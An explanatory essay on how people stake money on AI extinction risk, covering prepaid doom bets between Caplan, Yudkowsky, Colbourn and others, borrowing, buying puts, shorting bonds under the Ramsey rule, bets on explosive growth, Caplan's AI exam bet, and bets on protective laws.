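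A deed is a formal written promise that, in English law for example, can bind the person who makes it even if they get nothing in return. The arrangement is therefore a gift now and a promise of gifts later, with no stake or winner, which may help if a court would refuse to enforce a bet. Tyrone-Jay Barugh supplied the template, and bruce published a version for others to use and improve. It comes with no guarantee, since bruce chose the template for being easy to get and did not look for the most enforceable form.

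Colbourn repays only one and a half times what he received, compared with double in Grilo's bet, but he repays part of it much sooner. The real interest rate is between 20% and 21% a year, almost the same as in Grilo's bet. The early instalment reduces what bruce can lose to a later default, and gives some warning if Colbourn isn't going to pay.

The threshold of a billion people makes the deed more favorable to the pessimist than Caplan's bets. If AI killed nine-tenths of humanity and spared the rest, Caplan would still win, but Colbourn would owe bruce nothing. Nick Laing, a reader who offered Colbourn the same deal at half the size, was willing to raise the threshold to five billion because he thought a catastrophe that got that far would probably go on to kill almost everyone.

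### The other prepaid bets

Yudkowsky had taken money up front in two bets before the one with Caplan, and a LessWrong register of members' bets lists both. In 2008 a commenter called Unknown predicted that someone would build a superintelligent AI without any attention to "Friendliness", Yudkowsky's word for making an AI benevolent, and that the world wouldn't end. Yudkowsky asked whether money would be worth anything to Unknown in that situation, and offered to take $10 now and pay $1,000 if the prediction came true. Ignoring interest, the bet favors him by his own estimate if he thinks the chance of having to pay is less than 1%. But the bet has no deadline, and another reader wondered whether any attention to Friendliness, however slight, would release him from paying.

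In 2012 a user called MixedNuts paid Yudkowsky $100 in return for $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2112 if MixedNuts wins the bet. Yudkowsky calculated that this was a loan at 0.7% a year and said he felt vaguely guilty about taking it. He keeps the money if he dies, but they also allowed for one of them needing to be thawed from cryonic storage before settling the bet. MixedNuts wins only if life is still recognisable, meaning that most people have not been uploaded and that disease, old age and work still exist. Yudkowsky would therefore also win if a benevolent AI had abolished disease, old age and work.

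| Optimist and pessimist | Paid at the start | Owed, before inflation | Due | The pessimist owes the money if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown and Yudkowsky, 2008 | $10 | $1,000 | No date | The world survives a superintelligence built without attention to Friendliness |
| MixedNuts and Yudkowsky, 2012 | $100 | $200 | 2112 | Human life is still much as we know it |
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 1 January 2030 | Nonaligned AI has not ended the world |
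| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | January 2028 | Colbourn or an heir is alive at the end of 2027 |
| bruce and Colbourn, 2025 | $5,000 | $7,500 | July 2026 and January 2028 | More than a billion people are alive on each date |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 1 January 2030 | Nonaligned AI has not ended the world |

Only the four bets from 2017 onwards are about extinction, or something close to it, by a fixed date. Daniel Kokotajlo has made at least two other bets that end in 2030. He mentioned in 2022 that he had bet $1,000 with Tobias Baumann about two years earlier, but didn't give the terms. In the other, he took $1,000 and promised to return $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if Ramana Kumar judges that there is no AGI in 2030. That bet is about when AGI arrives, so he keeps the money if it does, even if everyone is fine.

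Caplan (2026) announced the bet with Colbourn in his newsletter, *Bet On It*, on 21 April 2026. It appears to be the newest prepaid doom bet. Colbourn had wanted it since at least 2024, when he wrote that he had tried to get Caplan interested, "to no avail". A reader of Caplan's announcement couldn't understand why pessimists weren't betting him much more. One reason is probably that Colbourn had trouble guaranteeing larger sums. At $250, Caplan can rely on Colbourn's word and easily absorb the loss if he doesn't pay.

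Colbourn's first instalment to bruce came due in July 2026, but neither of them seems to have said publicly whether he paid it. The bet with Grilo still appears to stand. In January 2028, if people are still here, Colbourn will owe Grilo €20,000 and bruce $4,375, both adjusted for inflation. Caplan's own $500 is due almost two years later, so he will be able to see first whether Colbourn pays them.

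## Other ways to stake money on AI risk

A pessimist who can't find anyone to prepay her can still stake money on her beliefs by borrowing, trading in financial markets, or betting on something short of extinction. Most of these test a different belief than Caplan's bets do, and some would pay her only when it was too late to spend the money.

### Borrowing

Caplan claims that sincere pessimists would borrow heavily and spend the money. The obvious reply is that they would have to repay their debts if humanity survives. Some people compare their position to that of a losing card player who "plays to her outs" by assuming that the one card that can save her is coming, because nothing she does matters otherwise. On this view, even someone who is 95% sure of doom should keep saving for the 5% chance of survival.

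The comparison with cards is misleading, because a player gets nothing from a hand she loses, while a person can enjoy the years before the end. Suppose someone will earn $50,000 in this decade and $50,000 in the next, can borrow without interest, and values each 1% rise in her spending equally. If doom might come between the two decades, her best plan is:

| Chance of doom | Spends this decade | Borrows | Has left for the next decade |
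|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50,000 | nothing | $50,000 |
| 10% | $52,600 | $2,600 | $47,400 |
| 50% | $66,700 | $16,700 | $33,300 |
| 95% | $95,200 | $45,200 | $4,800 |

Caplan is right that a pessimist should spend more now, but if she puts the chance of doom at 10%, the change is too small for anyone to notice. At 50%, she should borrow about a third of a decade's pay, if she can find a lender.

Timing is also a problem. Someone who expects the world to end by 2030 might take out a loan due that year, live through an AI boom, repay everything, and die when the world ends in 2032. She would have lost money on the loan despite being nearly right about AI.

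Borrowing also damages the reputation of anyone trying to persuade others. To a sceptical official, a campaigner who saves for retirement looks insincere, but one who has cashed in his pension to travel before the end looks like a crank. This explains why prominent pessimists might live conventionally, but not why none of them borrows quietly.

### Betting on a crash

The economist Tyler Cowen used to ask people who fear AI why they didn't short the stock market, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. The journalist Tom Chivers replied that shorting made no sense given his own beliefs. He expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make a short seller lose money. He also sees a real chance that AI kills everyone, and any profits would then be useless.

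Cowen answered in August 2026 in *Mistakes in financial economics*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He told the worriers to keep their shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money puts. A put gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a fixed date. It is out of the money if the fixed price is below the asset's current price, so it pays only after a fall and is usually cheap. Suppose a share index stands at 100 and a one-year put at 70 costs $1. If the index stays above 70, the owner loses the $1. If it falls to 40, the put is worth $30. At those prices, someone who buys one put every year comes out ahead if crashes that deep happen more often than once every thirty years.

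Cowen's strongest point is that many of the bad scenarios include a visible crisis before everyone dies. The puts would jump in value during the crisis, and their owner could sell them and spend the money. Even a scare might raise their value enough to make this possible. In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published an essay, written as if from June 2028, in which AI had wiped out white-collar jobs and consumer spending. It went viral, and share prices fell at about the same time. David Beckworth discusses the episode with the economist Basil Halperin in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), but claims only that the timing lines up.

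Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can profit from foreseeing doom, but he has said that a trade like this can work for other disasters. He gave the example of Wei Dai, a LessWrong writer who reported huge profits early in the Covid pandemic. Dai had guessed that puts would become more expensive once people noticed the virus.

Chivers's reply is a good reason not to short the market, but it doesn't rule out holding shares and some puts. Whether the puts are worth buying depends on how the buyer expects the disaster to unfold. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, says people worried about AI have mostly given him bullish investment advice. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off. Some recommend out-of-the-money calls, which give the right to buy at a fixed price and pay if the market soars. He thinks the opposing view for an investor is that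 AI is a bubble. The worriers and the enthusiasts both expect AI to transform the economy, and Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing for the worriers that their advice is so hard to tell apart from the enthusiasts'.

Cowen suspects that people who don't buy the puts believe, deep down, that AI won't turn out so badly. That doesn't follow for someone who expects AI companies to grow richer until an AI suddenly kills everyone, since her puts would expire worthless every year until then. It is a fair challenge to anyone who expects warning disasters first. Such a buyer might object that ten years of premiums at $10,000 a year would cost $100,000, but at the prices in the example, the puts she held in the year of the crash would pay $300,000.

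### Betting on interest rates

Share prices are a poor measure of what investors think about doom, because faster growth may push them up while the danger of extinction pushes them down. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in January 2023 that real interest rates should rise whether people expect faster growth or extinction. Someone who expects to be rich or dead in ten years has little reason to save. If people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

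The argument uses a standard equation called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of the economy. ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, which includes their chance of dying, and σ measures how strongly they prefer steady spending over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, a common benchmark for explosive growth from AI, gives 31%. A yearly chance of extinction adds to ρ. A 50% chance over ten years is about 7% a year, so if everyone believed this, real rates would be about seven percentage points higher.

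There is some evidence that people save and invest less when they expect to die early. Chow and colleagues cite research on Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60. People who learn early that they carry the gene are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives. These studies concern individual deaths, but there is almost no direct evidence on how interest rates respond to a risk of extinction.

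The thirty-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, far below what the rule implies for anyone who expects AI to bring doom or explosive growth soon. Chow and colleagues thought that either such AI was unlikely for thirty to fifty years, as market rates implied, or markets were wrong. In the second case, anyone who knew better could borrow cheaply or short long-term government bonds, which lose value when rates rise.

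Yudkowsky replied that shorting bonds wouldn't pay even if you knew for certain that everyone would die in 2030. A trader who is early makes money only when other traders come to agree with him, usually because they can see that his prediction has come true. Nobody would be left to see an extinction, so most of the market would have to be convinced a few years beforehand, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect people ever to agree on that. Professional traders also have little incentive to bet on doom, since they would be fired if they were wrong and dead if they were right. Yudkowsky imagines that, a week before the end, the shrewdest bond traders would take time off to be with their families instead of trading.

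He did accept that a person who knew the date shouldn't bother saving for retirement. This is close to Caplan's point about borrowing and doesn't depend on what anyone else believes. A loan gives the pessimist her money at the start, while a short position makes money only if bond prices fall in time.

One answer to Yudkowsky, similar to Cowen's argument about puts, is that interest rates could rise while traders still have time to collect. This could happen if growth and danger both increase before the end, perhaps with terrorists or armies using AI. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if the end comes as a surprise. It also applies only to doom, because traders who foresee an AI boom will be alive to enjoy their profits. Low rates are therefore better evidence against explosive growth than against extinction.

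Real rates have risen since 2022. Halperin put the thirty-year rate at 2.75% on 31 March 2026, up from 1.6% at the end of 2022 and the highest in 20 or 25 years. That rise cuts the price of a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years by about 29%, so a trader who took the advice of Chow and colleagues has probably made money. The ten-year rate, also 1.6% at the end of 2022, reached 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

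Halperin doesn't think this means investors expect AI to transform the economy. Rates are still within their historical range, and 30% growth would push them far higher. He admits that a smaller change, such as 5% growth, would be hard to detect.

AI may have raised rates in a more ordinary way. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the rise to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. But Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, found no sign that news about AI was responsible. They estimated the real rate that investors expect in the long run, which has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Its changes in the three days around each major AI release added up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise since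 2020, and they call the rest a puzzle.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found a similar pattern around 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall came around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner. The Ramsey rule seems to predict the opposite. In the simplest model, the fall in yields would mean that progress in AI led investors to expect slower growth, or to think extinction or limitless abundance less likely than before.

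Caleb Maresca gives another explanation in the abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. As Andrews and Farboodi explain it, the gains may go to people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds grow poorer and so want to save more. They note that the June 2026 version of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's paper also allows for rates to fall if AI makes the future so uncertain that people save as a precaution.

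So a pessimist who shorts bonds makes money only if other investors change their minds about AI before the end and respond by saving less. For anyone who can get a loan, borrowing is therefore a better way to bet on doom.

### Growth, output and exams

A bet on explosive growth needs no prepayment, because people should still be around to settle it. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* gives the terms of the largest public one, which dates from August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each, on very fast growth in the United States by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 and Andrew Ho $200,000 against their combined $60,000. Each dollar staked on fast growth can win four, so that side gains on average if the chance of such growth is above 20% ($60,000 ÷ $300,000).

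The fast-growth side wins if inflation-adjusted output per person in any quarter is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The bettors agreed to count only humans in the population, even if official statistics someday include AIs. The target is very high, since by Halperin's account US growth reached only about 4% in the boom of the late 1990s.

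If official figures show a qualifying quarter, the losers pay at once, unless growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, in which case they wait for the government's third estimate. If no quarter has qualified, the other side wins in early 2034. All sums rise with inflation, and nobody holds the stakes in escrow. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

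The early settlement helps a pessimist who thinks AI will first make the economy grow explosively and then kill everyone. She could win in 2030, for example, and still have time to spend the money. The winnings would be worth a bit less to her in a richer country. If everyone is 15% richer and a dollar is worth 13% less to her as a result, she needs about a 22% chance of winning to break even. But the bet tests beliefs about the speed of change, not the danger. MacAskill's side would also win if AI made everyone rich and harmed nobody, and nobody would collect if AI killed everyone without causing a boom first.

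Caplan has a bet with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, that covers disasters as well as booms. Under the terms in Caplan's post *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in at least one year by the end of 2044, the world's real output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is one in six. Output would have to grow by about 7.2% a year to quadruple in twenty years, and Karnofsky thinks his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period.

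Caplan judges the bet himself, and Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it even plausible that output crossed either threshold. Caplan has promised to count production that official figures might miss, such as AIs building things in outer space for their own purposes. If either man dies before the bet is resolved, backup judges Caplan has named can declare a winner, but no money changes hands. Karnofsky would therefore collect on a catastrophe that halved output if both men survived it, but not on extinction.

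The bet on Caplan's exams is a narrower test of what AI can do. ChatGPT had got a D on his labor economics midterm, and he thought the excitement about AI looked like mass hysteria. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, disagreed. Under the terms Caplan published in *AI Bet!*, he will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029. Barnett wins $500 if it gets an A or A- on at least five of them and loses $500 otherwise. If Barnett thinks the grading is unfair, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok.

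Barnett, who expected faster progress than Caplan did, paid his $500 first, in January 2023. In a doom bet the skeptic pays first, because someone who expects to die before 2029 can't expect to use winnings paid that year. Barnett was betting on exam grades, so he could expect to use his. The bet appears to be still open, but Barnett will very probably win once Caplan grades the full set, because models are now far better than the GPT-4 that got an A from Caplan in 2023. One reader objected at the time that good exam answers may not show that an AI can do useful work. Such answers are even weaker evidence that an AI could kill everyone.

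### Betting on protective laws

Simon Lermen suggests betting that governments will restrain AI, as an alternative to a prepaid doom bet. His examples include a federal moratorium on data centres before 2030, an agreement on advanced AI between the United States and China, and a federal AI safety law. The pessimist bets that such a measure will be adopted. She wins money if governments act, which gives her a better chance of living to spend it, and loses money if they don't, in which case she expects to die sooner anyway. Her opponent only has to doubt that the measure will be adopted, whatever he thinks about doom.

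This can make the bet attractive to her even at odds that look unfair. Suppose the law has a 10% chance of passing, and she gives herself a 90% chance of surviving if it passes and 50% if it doesn't. Out of 100 futures, she survives in nine with the law and 45 without it, so the law passes in one-sixth of the futures where she can use the money. If she would otherwise have saved her stake until then, she should pay up to about 17 cents, rather than 10, for a contract that returns $1 if the law passes.

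One drawback is that if many pessimists bought such a contract for this reason, its price would no longer show how likely the law is. Her stake would also be tied up until the bet settled, though she might prefer to spend it campaigning for the law. Whoever took the other side would have a reason to campaign against the law.

A more serious objection is that it is unclear in which scenarios money would be worth most. One reader, who wanted to use money to reduce the danger, thought money would matter little if excellent laws passed, because the problem would be solved, or if no law came close to passing, because nothing could be done. He thought it would be most valuable somewhere in between, and he couldn't tell which side of a bet would pay him there. Lermen answered that he was thinking of money people spend on themselves.

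But personal spending raises the same problem. Another reader pointed out that good laws might lead to a safe superintelligence that made nearly everything abundant, so that money hardly mattered. In the example above, if a dollar is worth only half as much to the pessimist when the law passes, the most she should pay for the contract drops from 17 cents to about 9. The law still has a 10% chance of passing, so the fair price is 10 cents, and at that price she should bet against it.
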